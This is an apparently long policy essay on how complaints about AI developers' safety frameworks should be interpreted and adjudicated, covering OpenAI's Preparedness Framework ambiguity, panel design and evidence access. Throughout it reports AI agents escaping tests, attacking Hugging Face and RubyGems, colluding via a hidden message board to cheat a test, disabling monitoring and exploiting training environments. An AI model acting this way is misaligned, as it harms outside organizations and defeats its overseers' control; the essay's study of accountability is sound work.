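Two features of the document support the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as requiring protection against misuse only for external deployment, so the drafters evidently put conditions there when they wanted them. An appendix also lists lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model is safe. The company would hardly need that argument if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy.

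OpenAI can answer that the column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to a risk. In the cyber row, misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping the company's own controls, and the row describes that risk only together with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is less natural, but a reasonable person could hold it.

At least one outsider had noticed the ambiguity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 blog post sharply critical of the company, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for High cyber capability. A footnote added that they might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the ambiguity to escape an accusation. It also shows that a careful reader could have found the problem ten months before the release, when fixing it would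 not have embarrassed anyone.

Because the commitment had no settled meaning, either side could have objected to a ruling against it. OpenAI could have complained that a panel was holding it to something it never meant to promise, and The Midas Project that the panel had let the accused company decide on release day what the commitment meant. The Midas Project had already argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

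The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, arguing that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI now owed the safeguards under its own reading of the commitment. His argument is strong for the models in the attack, but it can't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

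The attack also raised a new question about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model can reach that level by developing exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the attacking models had reached the Critical level, but he conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached it.

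### Two documents from one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it says is the one California law requires, and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Nolan's articles called the company's safety commitments legally binding in February and the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July. Anyone ruling on either complaint would therefore first have to decide which document bound the company at the time.

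The September complaint arose from the overlap. The Governance Framework describes a system of risk tiers, but according to Forlini, OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any major release since publishing it. Those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, the company had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just illustrated.

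OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the Governance Framework explains how those practices align with particular regulations. On that view, the newer document describes existing practices and does not commit the company to publishing a second set of grades.

Comparing the documents answers part of the complaint. In cyber offense, Tier 3 of the Governance Framework has almost the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely follows High. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, so anyone with both documents can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The biological and chemical tiers match in the same way. The Governance Framework sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to publish.

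Loss of control is much harder for OpenAI to explain. The OpenAI document defines three tiers for it and says that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. The Preparedness Framework covers only one part of the danger, AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI's best defense is that it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Someone would have to decide whether those words excuse the company from publishing an assessment, or only from being precise about it.

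No authority is known to have ruled on either complaint, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could end without settling what either framework means. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, that no independent body can resolve this kind of dispute before a model ships. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, has the final word when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them, so no complainant would regard them as neutral, however conscientious they are.

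### Reading unclear words

Courts have long interpreted unclear terms in standard contracts, such as insurance policies, against the party that wrote them. The same rule suits safety frameworks, which the developer writes alone, and it gives the developer a reason to look for ambiguities before its critics do.

But the developer may honestly have meant something narrower, and it will fight hard against a penalty for breaking a promise it didn't know it had made. American criminal courts can resolve serious doubt about a statute in the defendant's favor, partly because people should have fair warning before the state punishes them. California's penalties are civil, but a company facing one will also argue that it lacked fair warning.

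When a commitment is ambiguous, a panel can adopt the reading less favorable to the developer for future conduct and decline to punish past conduct that followed a reasonable reading. The developer then loses the argument about meaning without having to accept that it acted in bad faith. It should get this protection only once for each ambiguity, or it would have little reason to clear any of them up.

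A panel should also try other ways of finding the meaning before it resolves an ambiguity against the developer. Calvin and Mowshowitz saw no ambiguity in the February text, while OpenAI and the April 2025 post described it as ambiguous. If every disagreement among intelligent readers counted as an ambiguity, the developer would lose almost every contested case.

Another way to resolve doubt is to ask what the commitment is for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, does this. Signatories agree to interpret its commitments in light of their aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The stated reason is the pace of AI development, since a text read too literally will soon fail to cover new dangers. Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI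 Office.

Incident reporting shows why the approach is attractive. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but its definition dates from before the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which damaged no physical object. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about systemic risks. The guidelines don't bind courts or companies, but the Institute considers them and the Code together the most authoritative reading short of a court ruling.

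OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. If a regulator invokes a rule's purpose only after an incident, it is too late to guide the company, and the company will suspect the regulator of stretching the text to cover its case. The regulator can avoid both problems by publishing guidance beforehand.

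A commitment's purpose doesn't always favor one side. In the February dispute, OpenAI could argue that the safeguards exist to stop a model that can both hack and act alone, so a model that can't act alone doesn't need them. The Midas Project could argue that they exist to protect people from a danger OpenAI admits it can't measure well, so the company should install them before it is sure. A panel would have to choose between these purposes, and the losing side would see that it had made a choice. The European rule also applies to the Code's own commitments, but a panel that wanted to read a developer's framework the same way would need to announce that in advance.

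### Fixing the meaning in time

A developer that notices an ambiguity in its commitment can publish its interpretation before anything depends on it. This is the easiest remedy, and the developer is well placed to know what it meant. It also gives outsiders a chance to object while the developer can still change its plans.

A decision-maker still needs a standard for accepting these interpretations, or developers will use them to change their commitments without admitting it. The wording of the commitment must allow the developer's interpretation. If a framework promises an outside test before every release, the developer can reasonably explain what counts as an outside test, but saying that its own staff qualify would change the promise.

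Timing matters as much. Under California's 30-day rule for publishing changes, which OpenAI repeats in its own framework, a company could release a model on the day it changed its rules and tell the public four weeks later. The European Commission chapter is stricter, requiring a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If interpretations were also due two weeks before release, OpenAI's February clarification would have been late, because it came with the release.

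Even a deadline two weeks before release may be too late. The misalignment safeguards in the February dispute apply when OpenAI deploys a model widely inside the company, which can happen long before customers can use it. The deadline should therefore be counted back from the start of whatever the commitment governs, whether training, internal use or sale.

The panel applies the version of the commitment that was in force when the conduct began, so later changes can neither excuse the company nor condemn it. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and plans to review it at least once a year. The European chapter requires a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, so a panel can find the right version. A developer with several overlapping documents should also have to list them and state which one prevails.

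Freezing the text has a drawback when the new version is better. If a company discovers a danger and tightens its framework while a model is already in use, people will expect the tighter standard to apply. A panel can apply it to what the company does after the change, but should not treat the improvement as evidence that the earlier conduct was a breach. A company that expected this would put off making improvements.

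Freezing the text of a commitment can't stop a developer from promising less next time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A frozen version of that policy would apply only to complaints about the period before the change.

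Advance opinions do the most to settle what a commitment means, because a neutral decision-maker interprets it before either side has much to lose. A developer preparing a release would ask the decision-maker whether a clause applies. Its critics could submit their own reading, and the answer would be public. In 2025, OpenAI could have asked whether High cyber capability alone triggered the misalignment safeguards. If the answer had been yes, it could have built those safeguards or openly changed the framework.

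Tax authorities have long given taxpayers rulings on planned transactions, so advance opinions on AI safety commitments would have a precedent. American federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a regulator or specialist panel would have to provide these opinions.

A developer might describe its model selectively when asking for an opinion and then present the answer as approval of the whole release. An opinion should therefore bind the decision-maker only on the facts the developer disclosed. A body that had advised a company might also be reluctant to rule against it later. Publishing each question and answer would help, as would having different members hear any later complaint.

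Speed and cost are harder problems. OpenAI's three releases between June and September 2026 leave little room for a process that lasts months. Answering quickly requires people who understand the models, and there may be few to hire. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter recommended that the AI Office keep issuing guidance on how to comply, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. If anyone could request an opinion on anything, the body would also attract disputes that nobody would otherwise pursue, as New Jersey's arbitration program did, so it should answer only questions about a particular model or planned release.

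### Would strict readings reward vague promises?

Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke its framework, also points out that enforcement punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A competitor that had promised less could have done the same thing without breaking a commitment.

Other companies' disputes support his view to some extent. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but it could hardly dispute the score. Google made a looser promise, to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6%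 on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied. A panel that enforced only exact promises would rule against xAI but might have to clear Google.

Anthropic has separated its ambitious promises from its enforceable ones. Shortly before California's law took effect, it published a compliance document that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked the company against the compliance document would probably find it compliant.

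Rules of interpretation can make vague commitments less attractive to developers. Suppose a panel holds developers to the exact terms of precise promises, and reads unclear promises first by their purpose and then, if doubt remains, against the developer. Google's phrase then becomes riskier for a developer than xAI's number, and a company that wants to know exactly what it must do has a reason to write it down. If the panel instead resolved every doubt in the developer's favor, vague drafting would be the safest policy.

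Settling the meaning in advance works only where the company has made a definite promise. If a document promises only to consider appropriate measures, a panel can't interpret that as a duty to pause without inventing a rule after the event. Lawmakers therefore have to set a minimum. Gallagher contrasts the present arrangement with financial accounting, where an independent board, rather than the companies, writes the standards that auditors check them against.

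There is a respectable case for letting companies write the rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. His argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against requiring every framework to make a checkable promise on each of a short list of subjects. California could add such a list when it revisits its law, which it must do every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

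### A model clause

The clause below combines these rules. Under it, the April 2025 text would have governed the February complaint, and OpenAI's clarification would have come too late to count. If the panel found the arguments from purpose evenly balanced, it would have adopted the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI would have had to install the safeguards or openly amend its framework, but it would have faced no penalty for its past conduct, because its own reading was reasonable. In the September complaint, the cyber tiers would probably have mattered little. OpenAI would have had to show where it had published its loss-of-control assessments, or explain why the framework's qualifications excused it.

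The decision-maker applies the safety documents in force when the disputed conduct began. The developer publishes a dated list of these documents and states which one prevails if they conflict. The decision-maker accepts the developer's interpretation of a commitment if the words can bear it and the developer published it at least 14 days before the conduct began. Any other interpretation from the developer counts as an amendment and applies only to later conduct. If the words remain unclear, the decision-maker chooses the reading that best serves the commitment's stated safety purpose or, if purpose does not settle the matter, the reading less favorable to the developer. A developer that loses because the wording was unclear must comply from the date of the ruling, but it pays no penalty for earlier conduct that followed a reasonable reading, unless an earlier ruling or opinion had rejected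 that reading. A developer, or anyone with a serious interest in a planned model, may ask what a commitment requires before the conduct begins. The decision-maker invites comments and publishes an answer within 14 days, and it is bound by that answer while the text and the disclosed facts stay the same.

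## Choosing a decision-maker both sides can trust

If one of the parties applies these rules, the other has little reason to trust the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in this position in October 2026. The company lets outside researchers test its systems and rewards them for reporting weaknesses, provided they follow the program's rules. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents got in through ordinary third-party business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models.

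Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off their access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused the startup of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

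Anthropic may be right about the rules, but it wrote them, and Cathedral, the company it accused of breaking them, had just embarrassed it. Cathedral has interests too, since it sells cybersecurity and a successful break-in is good advertising. One of its founders also reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. No neutral person is known to have ruled on the accusation.

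The nearest thing to an outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, a security executive whom the Washington Post asked to review Cathedral's draft report. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better. His opinion helps establish how serious the weakness was, but not whether Cathedral told Anthropic everything it had done. Stamos also works for Cognition, which, like Anthropic, sells an AI coding agent. Nothing suggests that this affected his opinion, but a losing side could have cited it as a reason to reject his view.

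### What makes a judge seem fair

People seem to worry more about a judge's motives than about an opponent's. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, expected this because a third party who enters a dispute takes power from the people in it, who then have to wonder how the third party will use it.

In one study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute and rated how fair the process had been. They also rated whether anyone had considered what they wanted, whether the process had represented the facts accurately, and whether it had respected their dignity and rights. Only 74 had relied mainly on a mediator or arbitrator, while 637 had mostly argued or negotiated with the other person. Trust in people's good intentions correlated with ratings of fairness at .73 in the disputes with a third party and .56 in the others, where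 1 is a perfect correlation.

Students who take a dispute to a third party may differ from those who don't, so the researchers ran a second study in which everyone rated both kinds of method. They asked 345 American and Japanese students to imagine a quarrel over money or an insult, then rate persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration. Trust again correlated more strongly with fairness when a third party was involved (.31) than when the two sides dealt with each other directly (.20). Neutrality correlated less strongly with fairness for third-party methods (.43) than for direct ones (.57). The researchers argue that a trusted third party offers some assurance of neutrality, while an opponent offers none.

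These results support the importance of motives less strongly than they first appear to. In the second study, neutrality still had a higher correlation than trust, even with a third party. When the researchers put all the factors into one statistical model, only neutrality and respectful treatment had significant effects of their own. The questions also measured trust in the decision-maker's motives imperfectly. In the first study, one of the two trust questions was whether "the other person" had tried to be fair, which most naturally means the opponent, and neither study included a direct question about whether the mediator or arbitrator had good intentions.

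The findings on voice may matter more for the choice of a judge. Students who felt heard rated the process as fairer, with a correlation of .57 in the first study and .40 in the second. Once the researchers accounted for trust, neutrality and respect, the correlations fell to .10 and .03. People may value a hearing largely as evidence of what the decision-maker is like. If so, a panel that the losing side distrusts from the start would gain little by listening to it for longer. These correlations come from students with minor quarrels, so they can't establish this, but they are consistent with the Swedish classroom experiment on bias in the person running a vote.

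### The candidates

Six kinds of decision-maker could plausibly rule on a safety framework. The table shows how each usually works, though a good design could improve several of them.

| Decision-maker | Stake in the result | Expertise | Power to compel evidence | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own board | High, since the company appoints and pays it | High, with inside knowledge | Whatever the company allows | Usually none outside the company |
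| An evaluator working by agreement with the developer | Moderate, since it needs access next time | High | None beyond the agreement | None |
| A licensed private verifier | High if the developer chooses and pays it | Could be high | Depends on the license | Possibly to the licensing authority |
| An arbitration panel | Low in one case, higher if it hopes for repeat business | High if the parties choose experts | Some, with a court's help | Very narrow |
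| A regulator that investigates and decides | Moderate, since it has invested in its own case | Moderate | Strong | To a court |
| A court | Low | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | Strong | Full |

The first two know the most about the models but are the least independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. An evaluator in that position depends on the developer for both its current investigation and its next one. Its findings can be valuable and honest, but a complainant who loses will ask what the evaluator was not shown.

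Shana Mansbach, of the think tank Fathom, has proposed government-authorized private verifiers. She argues that governments can't keep up with AI and lack technical experts, according to dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Under her plan, governments would set the outcomes they want, such as child safety or keeping models under control, and independent organizations would compete to test for them. A developer that passed would gain a legal presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, which its opponents could try to rebut. Mansbach expects competition to improve the tests.

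Competition among verifiers could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one. A verifier that judged incidents might have to rule on a model it had certified, and finding the developer careless would mean admitting that its own certificate was unreliable. Verifiers would do better as witnesses, with someone else judging how reliable their certificates were.

Arbitration suits disputes in which the parties want a quick decision from people who understand the subject. American law lets arbitrators summon witnesses and documents and lets courts enforce the summons. But courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A more basic problem for complainants is that arbitration requires an agreement. The Midas Project has no contract with OpenAI, so it can't take the company to arbitration unless the company consents. A developer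 could solve this by putting a standing offer to arbitrate in its safety framework, open to anyone with a serious complaint, though this would be a real concession.

### Who enforces the laws now

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a court decides the case. The penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will have a similar role under the RAISE Act, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Illinois followed California's pattern, so its attorney general will presumably bring the cases.

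The great strength of these laws is that they keep the accuser and the judge apart, but they also let the attorney general decide which complaints reach a judge. If the Midas Project complains about OpenAI and the attorney general does nothing, the group has in effect lost, with no ruling to accept or reject. The attorney general is an elected politician with limited staff, so a decision not to sue may have nothing to do with the merits of the complaint. A short written answer to every serious complaint would let the complainant know whether the office found no breach or chose not to pursue one.

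A case that goes to court may still be decided without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges, not juries, decide claims for civil penalties under the state's unfair-competition law. That is one of the laws California is using against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, so the same institution gathers the evidence, accuses the company and decides whether the accusation is true. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

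Several procedural rights are meant to make up for this. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. For other measures, the Act borrows from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a decision must state its exact grounds and the company normally has at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In urgent cases, the hearing can follow the measure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people facing an adverse decision access to their own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets. The AI Act leaves the details to separate rules that the Commission itself adopts.

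A company that loses can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of the case, a power EU law calls unlimited jurisdiction. Critics of a company have much less recourse. The AI Act gives a formal right to complain only to downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their own products, so an advocacy group can send the AI Office information but has no formal standing as a complainant.

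The first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies' agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

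Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because it exempts research activities and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. If the Commission goes ahead, it will rule on the limits of its own power as well as on the companies' conduct. The companies could take the question of those limits to court, but probably only after the Commission had decided against them.

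### Fines without a jury

American agencies have often combined the roles of investigator and judge too, and in 2024 the Supreme Court restricted the practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, had accused hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. It brought the case before a judge on its own staff, and its commissioners reviewed the result and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held six to three that he was entitled to a jury.

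The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that the old common-law courts heard. The majority put the SEC's case in that class because it resembled a claim for fraud and sought money to punish and deter. The majority then held that securities fraud did not fall within the exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency. The dissenting justices replied that Congress had given many agencies the power to decide such cases and that the Court had accepted this for decades.

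Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, cited a report that the SEC had won about 90% of its contested cases before its own judges and 69% in court. A defendant who lost before the agency's judges would probably suspect bias after seeing those figures. The gap doesn't prove bias, though, because the SEC chose where to bring each case and may have kept the easier ones for its own judges.

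*Jarkesy* has no direct effect on the laws that now govern safety frameworks. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, and California's attorney general enforces its law in court anyway. The ruling would matter if Congress created a federal AI regulator with the power to fine. A fine for lying to the public about safety tests would be much like the SEC's case. A fine for skipping a required test might be treated differently, because the Court held in 1977 that an agency could fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and the *Jarkesy* majority did not overrule that decision.

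In June 2026 the Court held that an agency can still rule on a violation before a jury hears the case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. The companies argued that *Jarkesy* made the process unconstitutional and lost eight to one, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports. The Court reasoned that the FCC's order doesn't finally settle what a company owes. If the company refuses to pay, the government has to prove its case to a jury from the beginning.

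The FCC's process would be a good model for AI safety rulings. A specialist body could rule quickly, and a developer could then comply or, if it thought the ruling unfair, insist on a full trial. Litigants in the federal arbitration program had much the same choice, and many of those who thought the hearing fair accepted the award. However, the FCC's process gives this choice only to the accused. If the agency clears a company, the people who complained about it can't take the case to a jury. An AI body built on this model should give complainants at least some way to get a second opinion.

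### When the loser says others did the same

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to California's lawsuit partly by saying that it appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, which must have strengthened that impression.

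The complaint has some substance. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations, and California has not announced a similar suit against it. The difference may be justified, because the state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safeguards and cites a later episode in which the company's agents disabled monitoring. But a court will rarely ask why the attorney general chose this defendant, so OpenAI could lose a fair trial and still believe it was unfairly singled out.

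Consistency was the first of Leventhal's criteria, and the body that picks the cases can do more to ensure it than the judge can. The Commission sent requests for information to both companies, so neither can say that it alone had to answer. An American attorney general could send the same questions to every developer that reports an escape, publish the factors that lead to a lawsuit, and explain any difference in treatment when the suit is filed. This would take little effort and would force the office to check whether it had a good explanation for the difference.

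Even a careful decision-maker will sometimes rule differently on the same conduct, because some developers promise more than others. The best a panel can do is interpret every developer's safety framework by the same rules and tell the loser plainly that the rulings differ because the promises do. The EU's Code of Practice reduces the problem, since everyone who signs it accepts the same commitments.

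### Picking the panel

When a statute or a standing offer sends a dispute to a panel, the members can be chosen by a method that is easy to copy from commercial arbitration. An appointing body with no interest in the dispute keeps a public list of qualified people. For a panel of three, it sends both sides the same nine names. Each side privately strikes up to three and ranks the rest. At least three names remain, and if there are more, the appointing body uses the rankings to choose among them.

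Neither the arbitration studies nor the Swedish experiments tested whether people accept a ruling more readily from a judge they helped to choose. Having a say in the choice seems likely to help a little, if only because a losing side that left the judge's name on the list will find it awkward to call the judge biased.

Letting each side strike names does not produce a fair panel if the list itself is biased. If all nine candidates have worked for AI companies, the complainant can strike three and still face three panelists who have. Striking also favors the side that appears before the panel more often. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that American employees won less often, and won less money, when the arbitrator had handled other cases involving the same employer. A big developer would appear repeatedly and learn how each member thinks, while a small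 non-profit might appear once. Publishing every member's past rulings would narrow the gap, and so would barring members from hearing a second case about the same developer within, say, two years.

Everyone on the list should declare shares, past jobs, research grants, free access to a company's models, and public statements about the parties. Complainants should declare who funds them, since a competitor may be paying. Either side can then ask the appointing body to remove a person with a serious conflict of interest, without using one of its strikes.

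Disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse if nothing else is done about it. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this interest exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A panel member who has declared a friendship with a developer's chief scientist may likewise feel free to stop worrying that it will bias their judgment. Declarations are therefore useful only if some members are removed from the panel because of them.

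The decision-maker's fees should be fixed, regardless of who wins, and come from a common fund that all large developers pay into. Good experimental evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and their factories went on to pollute less.

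The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the pooled money from that of the rechecking. The regulator also had the power to compel factories to take part. If developers joined a common fund voluntarily, one that lost an important ruling could stop paying, and the others might quietly agree that the panel had become too expensive. A levy set by law avoids that, but it makes the panel dependent on legislators, whom developers can lobby.

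Investigations and rulings should be handled by different people. An investigator who has spent six months building a case wants to be right, and may honestly read an ambiguous log as confirmation. California already separates the two roles. In the EU, the Commission could move closer to this separation by adopting a practice from its competition cases, where a hearing officer from outside the investigating team protects the parties' procedural rights. But that officer doesn't decide the case, so the losing company could still say that its accuser had judged it.

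Separating investigators from judges can also be a formality. The SEC's judges did not investigate Jarkesy, but they worked for the agency that did, and two teams with the same employer will not look independent to the person they fined. Even complete separation leaves the judge dependent on the evidence the investigator chose to collect, and it adds weeks to a process meant to keep up with a model release every month or two.

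The hardest problem is finding nine people for the list. Most of the people who know how the strongest models behave work for the companies that make them, used to work for them, or hope to. Former employees are especially difficult candidates, because those who still hold shares have a reason to favor the company and those who resigned in protest will look biased against it. Academics often depend on the companies for access to models or for money. Banning panel members from working for a developer for two years after they serve would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but many of the best candidates would then refuse to serve, because a developer can pay them far more than any panel.

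The strict rule against ties would work better if it applied only to those who vote. If it were absolute, the panel would consist of people who had never read a model's test logs. A developer could reasonably object to that, and its engineers would say that the judges had not understood the evidence. A retired judge and two people who have ruled on technical disputes in other fields, such as aviation or medicines, would decide the case. Three experts with declared ties would advise them in front of both sides. The developer, the complainant and the panel would each choose one of these experts.

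Under this arrangement the voting members may follow whichever adviser explains things best, and the developer can afford the best explainers. The common fund should therefore pay for the complainant's expert too. Even then, only a few dozen people can answer some questions about these models, so a panel may have to choose between an adviser one side distrusts and no adviser at all.

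## Finding the facts when much of the evidence is secret

Even a panel that both sides trust has to find out what happened, and the accused company usually holds most of the records. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how much outsiders can find out. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

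### Three accounts of the attack

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on July 21 and promised a review by the company and outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI openly acknowledged some failures in the resulting technical report, published on August 26. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in late May an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet from the test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

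A company has little reason to invent such facts about itself, so a panel could safely rely on them. The company has more reason to leave facts out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had included almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at the company's offices, according to beSpacific's repost of METR's summary (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), says that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that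 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. The researchers looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had said that agents were using such message boards in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well its safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done, and whether the company had investigated itself properly.

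California's November 16 complaint addresses the safeguards, but no court has tested its allegations. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. According to Xinhua, the state also says that OpenAI told the public about only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. The state argues that nobody outside the company knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI gave so little in response to the subpoenas.

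| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's investigation | California's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The accused company, with advisers it chose | Three outside researchers | The accuser's lawyers |
| Evidence | The company's own records | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | Public material, subpoena answers and OpenAI's admissions |
| Period | From at least late May | Mostly July 7 to 13 | OpenAI's testing in general |
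| Main point | OpenAI missed warning signs | Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack | The attack was foreseeable (alleged) |
| Main gap | What the models and staff were thinking | Why the safeguards failed | Details of most of the 80 incidents |

OpenAI and California disagree about the facts less than one might expect in a lawsuit. OpenAI admits that it missed warnings, and California alleges that it "ignored or missed" them. They mainly disagree about whether a careful company would have stopped the tests, which depends on what the staff knew and how good the safeguards were. No independent investigator has published findings on either question.

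OpenAI has answered the suit through the press. It objected that the state had singled it out, and said it was engaging constructively with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had notified the affected organizations and "commissioned and published a separate independent report". The word "commissioned" makes METR sound like a contractor. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free, and a complainant who lost a case on METR's evidence would probably bring up that free access.

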